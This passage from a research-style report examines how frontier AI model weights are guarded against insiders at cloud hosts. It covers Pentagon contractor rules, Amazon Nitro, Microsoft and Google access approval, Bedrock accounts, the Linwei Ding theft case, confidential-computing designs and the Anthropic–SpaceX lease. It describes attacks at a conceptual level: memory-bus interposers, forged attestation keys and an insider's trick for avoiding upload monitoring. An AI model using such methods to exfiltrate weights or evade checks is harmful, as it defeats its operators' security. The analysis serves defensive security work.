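Within days, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems, according to ProPublica. He ordered a two-week review to look for similar arrangements elsewhere in the department's supply chain. Microsoft had by then said that its China-based teams would no longer provide technical help for the department's cloud, DefenseScoop (2025) reported.

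In August, the Department of Defense announced that it had sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern about a breach of trust. The department required a third-party audit of the escort program, including the code that Chinese nationals had submitted, and began a separate investigation into whether anyone had harmed its systems. In December, the department did not respond when ProPublica asked about the status of the two inquiries.

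The department updated its security requirements for cloud contractors in September 2025. They depart from Hegseth's position on foreigners by allowing "personnel from non-adversarial countries" to work on its systems under escort, ProPublica reported. Escorts must now be technically qualified in the system or code they give access to. The provider must also keep logs that identify the escort and the person escorted, and that record their countries of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed. An AI developer could put most of these requirements into a contract with a cloud provider.

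ProPublica reported that the annual defense policy law Congress passed in December requires Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to bar individuals from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department had to brief Congress on the changes by June 1, 2026, and then every year for three years.

Accounts of the ban differ on whether it depends on a person's location or citizenship. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain countries. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on citizens of those countries, even when Americans supervise them. A location ban would cover an American working in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen working in Seattle, and a citizenship ban would do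 the opposite. GovWin IQ's description may not match the final law, because it closely follows the House draft that Stefanik proposed in September in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025).

That draft's definition of indirect access included learning about a system's configuration, network layout or security controls. Under that definition, the engineers in China had indirect access to the department's cloud even though they never entered a command.

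Section 1513 of the same defense law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Defense Information Assurance Program*, also covers model weights. It requires the department to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and to apply it, through contracts, to companies that develop, store or host them. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. The section mentions insider threats only in connection with the department's own workforce, so it is unclear how closely a cloud provider's technicians will be examined under the framework. The department was due to update Congress by mid-June 2026.

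A commercial model the department buys may have the same weights as the version everyone else uses, so a strict reading of section 1513 could cover copies in ordinary data centers. The department probably won't apply it that broadly, because Congress told it to tailor the rules narrowly and to weigh the harm of slowing AI development. The other new rules cover only the department's own cloud systems. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used similar escorts in a separate government cloud, whose customers included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

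### Amazon's Nitro System

An escort has to judge any command an engineer might send. Cloud providers can avoid much of that problem by limiting which commands exist. Amazon Web Services (AWS) takes this approach with its Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath its modern rented servers.

On a conventional cloud server, a general-purpose operating system manages the customers' virtual machines, and an administrator can log in to it. Amazon moved most of that work, such as networking and storage, onto separate cards inside the server. It left a small program on the main processor that divides the server among virtual machines and has no login. Staff who maintain a server must choose from a fixed set of administrative commands. Amazon says that each command requires authorization and is logged, and that no command can read a customer's data. If that is true, a malicious engineer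 can restart a server but has no command for reading its memory.

Amazon hired NCC Group, a British security company, to review these claims. In its 2023 report, NCC Group said it found no gaps in the design that would undermine them. The claims it reviewed included that servers run only tested and signed software, and that no employee can put code directly onto a server. This is better evidence than Microsoft offered for Lockbox, because anyone can read which claims the reviewers considered. However, Amazon paid for the review, as Microsoft paid Kratos. NCC Group also assessed the design at a single point in time, so its review cannot show that every server in use today follows that design.

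Amazon can change the mechanism because it designs the cards, writes the software and signs the updates. A lone employee should not be able to do this. An executive who wanted a customer's weights would need several engineers to write, approve and release a version that could read memory, any of whom might object or report it. The customer would have little chance of noticing. The customer can check signed measurements of some of the software it runs, but Amazon's system produces the signature. For the layer underneath, the customer relies on NCC Group's report and on Amazon's service terms, which promise that staff have no technical means of reading customer content on these machines. If the customer discovered that this promise was false, it would have grounds to sue.

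Nitro also doesn't stop technicians from physically reaching the hardware, so Habryka's point about someone with tools at an open machine still applies to any data that is unencrypted in memory or in transit between chips. Protecting that data requires memory encryption for the AI chips as well as the main processor.

### Staff approval at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft and Google also restrict their staff's routine access, and they let customers take part in some of the decisions. Microsoft says that its engineers have no standing permission to see customers' data. An engineer who needs it for a support case requests temporary access, which expires when the job is over. Customers who turn on a feature called Customer Lockbox can approve or refuse such a request themselves. (This differs from the internal Lockbox review that Microsoft mentioned to ProPublica, in which its own employee decided.)

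Microsoft does not seek a customer's prior approval through Customer Lockbox during an emergency such as a major outage, when a government legally demands data, or when an engineer repairing the underlying platform happens to see customer data. The last exception matters most for weights, because such repairs can bring staff close to a running model. Microsoft runs the approval system and decides which jobs go through it. A customer can check the requests it received but has no independent way to find out about access that never generated a request.

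Google's Access Transparency feature logs Google employees' actions on customers' data and the reason for each one. A second feature, Access Approval, requires the customer's consent beforehand, with exceptions for outages and legal demands. Customers can also keep their encryption keys outside Google and refuse a request to use one if they don't accept the stated reason. This gives them real control over stored files but less over a running model, because Google's machine has already received the key and the weights are in memory.

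Google can change all of these features, but it requires a second person to review code before it runs on production systems, and its servers are meant to reject unreviewed programs. This makes it difficult for one engineer to change the features secretly. The customer still depends on Google to write the log honestly and cannot inspect the review process.

Microsoft's escort system allowed broad commands and relied on weak reviewers. Microsoft's and Google's approval systems use better-informed reviewers, but a customer who receives a request to "investigate high memory use" may know no more than an escort did about whether it is necessary. Amazon's Nitro relies less on review because it is designed to leave out the dangerous commands. For a file as valuable as a frontier model's weights, Amazon's approach seems better in principle. Its main weakness is its heavy dependence on the few people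 who can change the design.

### Whose account holds the weights on Amazon Bedrock

All these protections are meant for a customer who rents machines and keeps its own data on them. An AI developer whose model is sold through Amazon Bedrock instead delivers the model to Amazon. Bedrock lets AWS customers send prompts to models from several companies, including Anthropic. Amazon's documentation describes a "model deployment account" for each model provider in each region where Bedrock operates. Amazon's Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and Amazon copies the developer's model into them.

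The developer has no access to the accounts, so it cannot see the logs or the prompts and answers of Bedrock's customers. Amazon presents this as a privacy protection, and for a bank that doesn't want Anthropic to read its documents, it is one. For the developer, it also means that a copy of its most valuable file sits in an account it cannot inspect. Under the documented arrangement, access divides up roughly as follows:

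| Group | Amazon's copy of the weights | Customers' prompts and answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's developer | No access | No access |
| Amazon's Bedrock team | Owns the account and installs the software that loads the weights | Runs the software that processes them |
| Amazon staff who maintain the servers | No login to the host, according to Amazon | No login to the host, according to Amazon |
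| Data-center technicians | Can reach the hardware | Can reach the hardware |
| A Bedrock customer | Can only send queries | Can see its own |

Nitro protects an account holder from the people who maintain the servers. On Bedrock, the account holder is another Amazon team, so Nitro alone does not protect the developer from that team. That protection depends on Amazon's rules for the team and on how Amazon builds the service. Amazon says Mantle, a newer Bedrock engine, has no tools for logging in interactively and runs only signed software. This would apply Nitro's approach to the Bedrock team's access, although Amazon would still sign the software.

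Anthropic may have negotiated more than the general documentation describes. Its ASL-3 protections, which Jason Clinton said also cover its cloud deployments, would be hard to apply without some influence over these accounts. For example, Anthropic might require Amazon to get its approval before changing the software that loads Claude, or to send it separate logs about the weights. Neither arrangement would show Anthropic what Bedrock's customers write.

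### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by a cloud company's employee involved the company's technology rather than a customer's data. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centers. US prosecutors said he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. They eventually counted more than a thousand files, which described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, and a custom network card.

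Ding's job gave him access to the information, so he did not have to break in. According to the indictment, he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. This helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because Google's monitoring was more likely to flag uploads of the original files.

A month after the first uploads, a Chinese technology company offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer. He spent about five months in China from October 2022, and by May 2023 he had founded his own AI company there while still employed by Google. Prosecutors said that in December 2023 another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States to make it look as though he was at work when he was in China. Entry logs record where a badge was scanned, so they are weak evidence of where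 its owner was if a colleague is willing to help.

Google first noticed an upload in early December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. He resigned later that month, after booking a one-way flight to Beijing. Google then learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had started about 19 months before. The FBI searched his home in January 2024, the day before his flight.

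Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and later added charges of economic espionage. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The maximum sentence was 15 years for each espionage count and 10 years for each theft count.

Like Khan's notebook, Ding's method suits designs and techniques rather than weights. Limits on outgoing data would do little to stop it, since a few thousand pages of text take up almost no space. The information he took could still matter to an AI developer whose model runs on a provider's machines, because detailed knowledge of the chips, network cards and management software would help an attacker look for a way to reach the weights.

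Google also had advantages in this case that a developer using another company's cloud would lack. It owned the secrets, employed Ding, and held the badge records and network logs. It still took more than a year and a half to find the first uploads, and it found them by searching records that an outside customer could not have seen.

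## Confidential computing and trust in hardware vendors

Confidential computing is meant to keep cloud administrators from reading the weights of models that run on the servers they operate. It relies on secrets and circuits inside the chips, so the developer has to trust the chipmakers instead of the administrators. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with cheap equipment and a few minutes at an opened server could defeat much of the protection. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks.

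*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic, gives a detailed public design for protecting a model this way. Habryka cited the paper in his case against Anthropic. It covers inference, which means running a finished model to answer prompts, but not training or backups, so a company could follow the design exactly and still have the weights stolen from a forgotten copy.

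### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the protected memory, including the host machine, the network and the storage. The developer therefore encrypts the weights before uploading them. The file is useless without the key, so the provider can keep it in ordinary cloud storage.

When a server starts, the provider's software opens an enclave, a part of the machine that the hardware closes off from everything else, including the operating system. Inside it, a small program called a loader receives the weights, decrypts them and runs the model. The loader contains no secrets of its own. Both companies can read its source code and compile it separately to check that the finished program matches. If the provider built the loader alone, it could add a function that copies the weights out.

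During startup, the hardware computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of each piece of software it loads. The processor then signs a report, called an attestation, that contains the measurements and a new public key from the enclave. An AI chip that supports confidential computing also signs a report about itself.

The enclave sends the evidence to a key service, which holds the key to the weights. The service checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the measurements with a list of approved ones. If everything matches, it encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Only the enclave can decrypt this reply, so anyone who intercepts it cannot get the key. The enclave then uses the key to decrypt the weights inside protected memory and passes them to the AI chips.

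Outsiders still have some power at every step:

| Step | Cloud administrator | Technician at the machine | Chip maker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store the encrypted weights | Can copy the file and wait for a way to decrypt it | Can take the disk, with the same result | Has no special access |
| Start the server and the loader | Can start an altered loader, which the later check should catch | Can attach a device to the hardware | Could have built in a flaw |
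| Sign the report | Can run an old loader with a known flaw | Can forge reports after extracting a chip's signing key | Can certify a fake chip as genuine |
| Check the report and release the key | Can change the rules, if the service runs in the provider's cloud | Can attack the key server, if it is in his building | Can obtain the key with a false report |
| Decrypt the weights and run the model | Can intercept traffic or shut the model down | Can extract secrets from main memory on many current servers | Can sign firmware that weakens the protection |

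Good hardware cannot stop a developer from mistakenly releasing the key to an insecure enclave. Suppose the developer replaces a flawed loader but forgets to delete the old version's measurement from the approved list. An administrator can start the old loader, which passes the check because the attestation report identifies it correctly and its measurement is still approved, and then exploit the flaw. The developer could make a similar mistake by releasing the key to an enclave in debug mode, which lets someone outside the enclave inspect the running program.

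### Who runs the key service

It is most convenient to run the key service in the cloud provider's key-management system, but the provider then holds both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider could bypass the rules on who may use the key. An attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could also decrypt the weights by making a simple change to those rules. This arrangement might still stop a technician who has no rights over the key service, but it would do little against the executive in Habryka's scenario.

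The developer can instead run the key service on machines it controls, perhaps in another company's cloud. It then has to defend a connection over the internet and write software that checks attestations correctly, which is difficult, but it gets its own record of every key release.

A third option is to run the key service inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. Such a service is awkward to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage and would lose the key whenever they restarted.

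For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. That would suit a model with a few approved users, but a public service that starts new copies of the model whenever demand rises would need the key service connected most of the time.

### Nvidia's chips and the cost in speed

AI chips are separate from the main processor, so an enclave on the processor doesn't automatically protect weights after they move to the AI chip. Nvidia added confidential computing to its AI chips with the H100, a Hopper-generation chip. With Hopper, a customer who wanted several connected chips had to take the whole connected group. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says that Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation lets a provider divide an eight-chip server into protected groups of one, two, four or eight.

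They tested the B300, a Blackwell chip, while Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the related B200. The losses depended heavily on the software:

| Test | Source | Loss of throughput |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B200, one chip, tuned software | Asad and Grunseid | Under 1% |
| B200, four chips, tuned software | Asad and Grunseid | About 1.5% |
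| B200, eight chips, tuned software | Asad and Grunseid | About 3% |
| B200, one chip, standard software | Asad and Grunseid | 34–39% |
| B200, eight chips, training a model | Asad and Grunseid | 10–13% |
| B300, standard software, heavy load | Yin and Wang | 13–27% |
| B300, online service with limited traffic | Yin and Wang | About 1% |

With confidential computing turned on, the AI chips calculate almost as fast as they do without it. The delay comes from moving data and commands between the protected processor and the AI chip, because each transfer has a fixed setup time and many transfers have to wait their turn. Standard serving software makes many small transfers and tries to run them at the same time. In one B300 test, Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of the lost speed by turning off a single scheduling option.

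A developer that loses 3 percent of its throughput needs about 3 percent more machines to serve the same customers. At a 26 percent loss it needs 35 percent more, which few companies would accept when chips are scarce. The tuned results are therefore important for adoption, but both teams that produced them work for companies in the confidential-computing business and so have an interest in the outcome. Yin and Wang also ran most of their tests only once.

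Neither team measured a model spread across several servers. A server's eight B200 chips have just under 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, so a larger model would have to send data between servers over a network, which these results don't cover. Within a single B300 server, Yin and Wang found that attestation lets a customer check the chips but not the program the provider's administrators run to configure the switches connecting them. Encryption on the links limits what an administrator could learn by misdirecting the traffic.

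The two papers also disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the AI chip's own memory. Asad and Grunseid say they are, whereas Yin and Wang say the chip only blocks unauthorized access. Yin and Wang have the better evidence, since they cite a separate study of the architecture and measured memory speeds close to normal. If they are right, someone who tapped that memory could read the weights. But it sits in the same sealed package as the processor, which makes it much harder to tap than the main memory modules that plug into a server.

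### Google's and Amazon's chips

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's own AI chips as well as Nvidia's. Jang writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's chips do not yet support confidential computing. She points out that a developer's weights are only as safe as the weakest chip or site it uses, so protecting only the Nvidia machines would leave a thief with an easier target.

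Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post that accompanied the joint paper, acknowledged that not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing. It did not name those chips, but it linked to Nvidia as an example of a designer that had already added support, so Anthropic presumably meant Google's chips, Amazon's or both.

Anthropic described a design in which a small loader would run in its own virtual machine, separate from the much larger software that serves users, and only the loader would see decrypted weights. The loader would accept only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires review by several engineers. The rest of the serving software could then change often without putting the weights at risk.

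This design protects the weights from flaws in Anthropic's software, but less so from the provider. Anthropic wrote that the features for sharing encrypted memory with an AI chip were not yet well established. Until they were, it would rely on its computing providers to secure the data centers and the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines. On Amazon's chips, the main barrier to administrators would probably be Nitro rather than encryption in the AI chip. The design as described would not stop a technician with the right equipment.

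### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Main memory is on removable modules outside the processor, so the processor encrypts data before sending it there. In 2025 university researchers disclosed three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot:

| Attack | Researchers | What it broke | Access needed | Equipment cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
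| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Intel and AMD protection on servers with DDR4 memory | Brief access to the motherboard, plus high privileges | Under 50 euros |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel protection on servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access | At most about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and van Schaik, LLC | Intel and AMD protection on servers with newer DDR5 memory, and Nvidia's attestation | Physical access, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |

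The figures for Battering RAM come from KU Leuven, and the range that includes WireTap comes from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. For their own setup, they used second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that TEE.fail takes three minutes.

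None of the attacks breaks the encryption algorithm. On these processors, the same data written to the same place in memory always looks the same after encryption, so an observer can work out secrets from the repetition. Intel's older chips for personal computers varied the result with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this protection on servers when it raised the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A large model needs that extra memory, so developers can't simply go back to the older method.

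An attacker with access to the memory slot doesn't have to read out a terabyte of weights, because a key of a few dozen bytes would decrypt the whole file. TEE.fail extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to prove it is genuine, from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. The researchers could then forge attestations for computers with no protection, and pass off a report from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as their own. They also broke applications that relied on dstack, the launch software that Yin and Wang used in their tests.

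If a key service accepts attestation reports from any genuine Intel processor, a thief could therefore obtain the model's decryption key without touching the servers that run the model. He could attack a processor he had bought himself and send the service a forged report. He would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to contact the service, and a cloud administrator might have both.

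The developer can reduce this danger by releasing keys only to specific, listed processors in guarded buildings. Some blockchain projects began to adopt such lists or similar location checks after the disclosure. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a related scheme in which an organization vouches for its own machines. These measures keep out strangers, but the provider's technicians still have physical access to the approved processors. If Amazon vouches for a server, the developer again relies on Amazon to control its staff.

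### "Out of scope"

Intel responded to the TEE.fail attack in an announcement also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), saying that it still considered physical attacks of this kind out of scope. AMD said the same of Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and of TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and planned no fix for either.

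That position is reasonable for a bank that trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings and worries about hackers, other customers or a careless administrator, but it doesn't help a developer that regards the technicians as possible thieves. KU Leuven's researchers listed data-center maintenance staff among the people who could carry out Battering RAM, and said the attack could leave no trace. If Anthropic was as well protected against such people as Holden Karnofsky believed in November 2025, memory encryption on the affected processors could not have been its only protection.

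The attack requires high privileges, which offers some defense. At a cloud provider, the person who replaces memory modules may not be allowed to change the operating system, so a thief might need an accomplice. A provider that keeps the two jobs separate, and requires a second person at any open server, would make the attack much harder. For SL4 and SL5, RAND requires an enclave that includes protections against physical attack, according to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their threat models, so guards and procedures would have to provide that protection.

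### Fixes and attacks since then

The main weakness remains. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it could not change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) also concludes that a fix requires new hardware.

Chip makers sometimes fix vulnerabilities that they consider out of scope. Researchers found another way to attack AMD's protection, through the small security processor inside its server chips, which also required physical access. AMD considered the attack outside its threat model but released firmware fixes in December 2025, as it reports in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. AMD probably addressed this one because new firmware could solve the problem.

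*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. Because the attack needs no physical access, an administrator with enough control over a server might now be able to carry out a theft that had seemed to require a technician. Milan is an older generation, and the result does not show that current AMD chips have the same flaw. A developer could refuse to release keys to Milan servers if its provider has enough newer machines.

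A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack in which researchers recovered model weights by observing encrypted memory.

### What the hardware vendor still controls

The chip maker decides which signing keys are genuine. An employee might misuse that authority to certify a key that doesn't belong to a protected chip, or a government might compel the company to do so. The key service would then accept the signature as valid and release the weights. Requiring separate reports from Intel and Nvidia should help, because a thief would have to defeat both checks, but TEE.fail showed that a valid Nvidia report can come from a computer other than the one being checked.

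The maker also signs the firmware that enforces the protection. In February 2025 Google found a weakness in AMD's signature check that let others load their own code into the processor, according to Unmitigated Risk. A malicious update with a proper signature would be harder to notice, since customers usually can't read the source code. Attestation can identify the firmware version, so a developer could delay approving a new one, but that would leave known flaws unpatched for longer. A vendor employee would face much the same obstacles as an Amazon engineer who wanted to change Nitro, since he would have to get the update through his company's release process and wait for the cloud provider to install it.

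Servers usually contain a separate management controller, which staff use to restart a machine or update its firmware remotely, even when the main system is off. Its software often comes from the server's manufacturer, another outside company. Confidential computing is designed on the assumption that the controller is hostile, so an enclave should keep its secrets even from someone who has control of the controller. But a remote attacker can use the controller to do some of what a technician can, such as changing how the machine starts. Attestation should reveal many such changes, provided the chip measures the part that the attacker altered.

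Repairs also create a problem, because the developer can verify which company made a replacement processor but not who handled it on the way to the data center. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list tampering before installation among supply chain risks. If the developer keeps a list of approved processors, it has to decide whether to add the new one, usually on the word of the technician who installed it.

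Encryption makes returned and discarded parts safer, because the disks hold only encrypted weights. The memory on an AI chip also loses its contents when the power is off. But a processor still contains the secret it uses for attestation. A thief who obtained a discarded processor that was still on the approved list could extract the secret without time pressure and use it to forge reports. The developer should therefore remove a processor from the list before it leaves the building. Urenco's partners have a similar duty to keep protecting centrifuges that have failed.

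### A supplier's employee and TSMC's secrets

Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, sells chipmaking machines to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple. In 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors brought a case in which a Tokyo Electron employee had allegedly obtained TSMC's secrets just by asking for them.

The employee had worked at TSMC before joining Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Prosecutors said he asked former colleagues for confidential information about TSMC's 2-nanometer manufacturing process, then its most advanced. He allegedly wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would choose them for mass production. TSMC noticed unusual activity and reported it.

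In August 2025 prosecutors charged him and two people who had worked at TSMC, and asked for prison sentences of 14, nine and seven years. Tokyo Electron dismissed the employee and said it had found no evidence that the information had reached outside companies. In December prosecutors also charged the subsidiary with not doing enough to prevent the theft, and asked for a fine of NT$120 million, roughly $4 million.

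Encrypted memory would not have helped, because people with legitimate access allegedly passed on what they knew. The business relationship made this easier, because a company that supplies manufacturing equipment has good reasons to ask how its customer will use it. One more technical question may not seem suspicious, especially from a former colleague. Chip vendors' engineers have similar conversations with AI developers, and an engineer who helps a developer speed up a model may learn how the model is built. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to compartmentalize this kind of know-how.

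Support work can also expose the weights themselves. Nvidia disables its detailed performance tools in confidential mode because their measurements could leak protected data. Asad and Grunseid had to switch on a debug mode to trace some of the delays they studied. A developer under pressure to fix a slow or failing system might do the same, or turn off the protection, while the vendor's engineers are connected to the system. The developer could avoid this risk by giving the engineers a machine with a dummy model of the same size, though some faults might not appear there.

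### Which developers have confirmed using it

One critic of Habryka believed that Claude's weights were already running in a locked-down part of the processor. Anthropic's publications do not confirm this. In June 2025 Anthropic said that it was working on a system based on the loader design, but that the work was at an early stage and it was too soon to predict the outcome. In 2026 it considered studying confidential computing for its research and development, but chose other projects. The public goals in Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap do not mention confidential computing, although Anthropic has redacted parts of the document. Anthropic may use the technology on some machines without saying so.

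Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* offers firmer evidence from a smaller AI developer. Cohere sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted, which runs its models in protected virtual machines whose memory the cloud operator cannot read. Cohere presents this mainly as protection for customers' data, but it would also protect model weights in the same memory. An Intel service checks the attestation reports, so when the server has an Intel processor, Intel both makes the chip and decides whether its report is valid.

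More developers may follow for the sake of privacy. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, gives one writer's forecast of about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027. If they do, customers will have privacy reasons to ask who holds the keys and which chips the service accepts, and the answers would also help show how well the weights are protected.

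## Claude in a rival's data center: the SpaceX contract

Hardware cannot yet keep every technician away from a model's weights, so a developer that rents machines also has to rely on its contract with the host. In May 2026 Anthropic signed such a contract with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX had acquired xAI, which develops Claude's competitor Grok. In February Musk had accused Claude of bias against several groups and called this "misanthropic and evil", as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* recounts.

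Anthropic was short of computing power. It had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX was struggling to use its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis. It ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026).

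### The terms

Anthropic initially rented all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, while xAI worked at the separate Colossus II. By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips across both sites. SpaceX said in its IPO prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. It also said it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, so Anthropic was renting machines at a site where a competitor was training a model.

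Under the first public version of the prospectus, from May 20, either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, as quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX added in June that neither side could do so until three months had passed. Between those two disclosures, Musk called the deal a six-month lease and said that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. He probably meant the shortest time the deal could last, three months plus the notice period.

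The two companies later enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's filings with the prospectus that Anthropic published on October 26 for its own listing. By then, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December. SpaceX had also signed a second competitor, Google, which agreed in June to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). Virginia Business gives the terms on which either side can end the agreement.

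| | Anthropic, June 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 | Google, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Total if the deal runs to the end | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | About $30 billion |
| Earliest notice | After three months | January and March 2027, for separate agreements | After December 31, 2026 |
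| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the same terms in an amended prospectus on November 10. The next day, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts circulated on X, according to which the deal would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but he expected the opposite. By mid-November, neither company was reported to have given notice.

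### What the companies have said about security

The US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements with its prospectus. SpaceX replied that it did not have to, because its business was not "substantially dependent" on them. Instead, it published a summary covering price, capacity, notice and ownership. It does not mention who administers the machines, who may enter the halls, whether Anthropic has a separate network, or who holds the keys to the weights. Press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus also focus on the financial terms. The two companies may have agreed on strong protections and kept them confidential, since the details would help an attacker.

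Claude's weights are very probably on SpaceX's machines. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic would use the capacity mainly to answer Claude subscribers' prompts, and a machine has to load the weights to do that. The chips at Colossus 1 include Nvidia's H100, H200 and GB200, from generations that support confidential computing. That doesn't mean Anthropic has turned it on there, and someone with physical access might be able to defeat it.

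Colossus 1 should be easier to protect than Colossus II. Anthropic has the whole site, so SpaceX could in principle keep Grok's engineers out and admit only a short list of technicians. That would also satisfy RAND's SL3 rule against sharing machines with other cloud customers. SpaceX's staff have good reasons to be at Colossus II. Separate halls and management software would help there, but the same people might still repair both companies' machines.

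SpaceX also built Colossus mainly for its own models. Amazon designed Nitro to keep its staff out of the computing of customers who did not want to trust them. A company that builds computers for itself has less need for such a barrier, because its administrators are supposed to have access to everything. SpaceX may have added a barrier for Anthropic and Google, but its summary does not describe one.

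The short notice period limits the time Anthropic would have to remove Claude from the machines before SpaceX gets them back at the end of the lease. SpaceX told investors that it could reallocate the capacity to its own projects, so a server that ran Claude one month could be training Grok the next. Anthropic would need to erase the disks, or destroy the keys if it had encrypted everything, and check that no backup remained. Ninety days should be enough for this if SpaceX cooperates.

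### Musk's "right to reclaim"

Anthropic might lose SpaceX's machines in less than 90 days if Musk has the power he claimed on X in May. He wrote that SpaceX would supply AI companies that were taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity, but could take its machines back if a customer's AI did things that "harm humanity". Willison, who quotes the post, remarked that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

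The claim comes from Musk's post. Fortune (2026) called it a "kill-switch clause" but noted that the press release did not contain it, and NDTV wrote that the contract "allegedly" includes a "Humanity Clause". SpaceX's summary of the agreements does not mention such a clause either. Musk may have been describing a real clause, or he may have been describing an ordinary right to cancel in moral terms.

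SpaceX would have little need for a humanity clause once it can end the contract with 90 days' notice. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission that either party could use this exit "without adverse contractual consequences", and its description does not say that a reason is required. A separate right to reclaim the machines would matter most before January 2027, when neither side can yet give ordinary notice, or if it took effect immediately. If it did take effect immediately, Anthropic could lose access to the servers while its weights were still on them.

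### What a contract can require

SpaceX has disclosed only a few of the terms that could protect the weights. The last column of this table describes general commercial practice, which varies and may differ from what the two companies agreed to.

| Term | What it could do | In SpaceX's summary | Common practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | Gives the developer a legal claim to any copy | Yes, Anthropic keeps its models and data | Standard |
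| Limits on use and access | Forbids the host to read or copy the weights | Not mentioned | Cloud providers usually promise to use customers' data only to provide the service |
| Audit | Lets the developer check that the host follows the rules | Not mentioned | Customers usually get an outside auditor's report and no right to inspect the site themselves |
| Vetting of named staff | Lets the developer know who can reach the machines, and object | Not mentioned | Unusual outside government work |
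| Notice of incidents | Requires the host to report a breach quickly | Not mentioned | Common, though often only for confirmed breaches |
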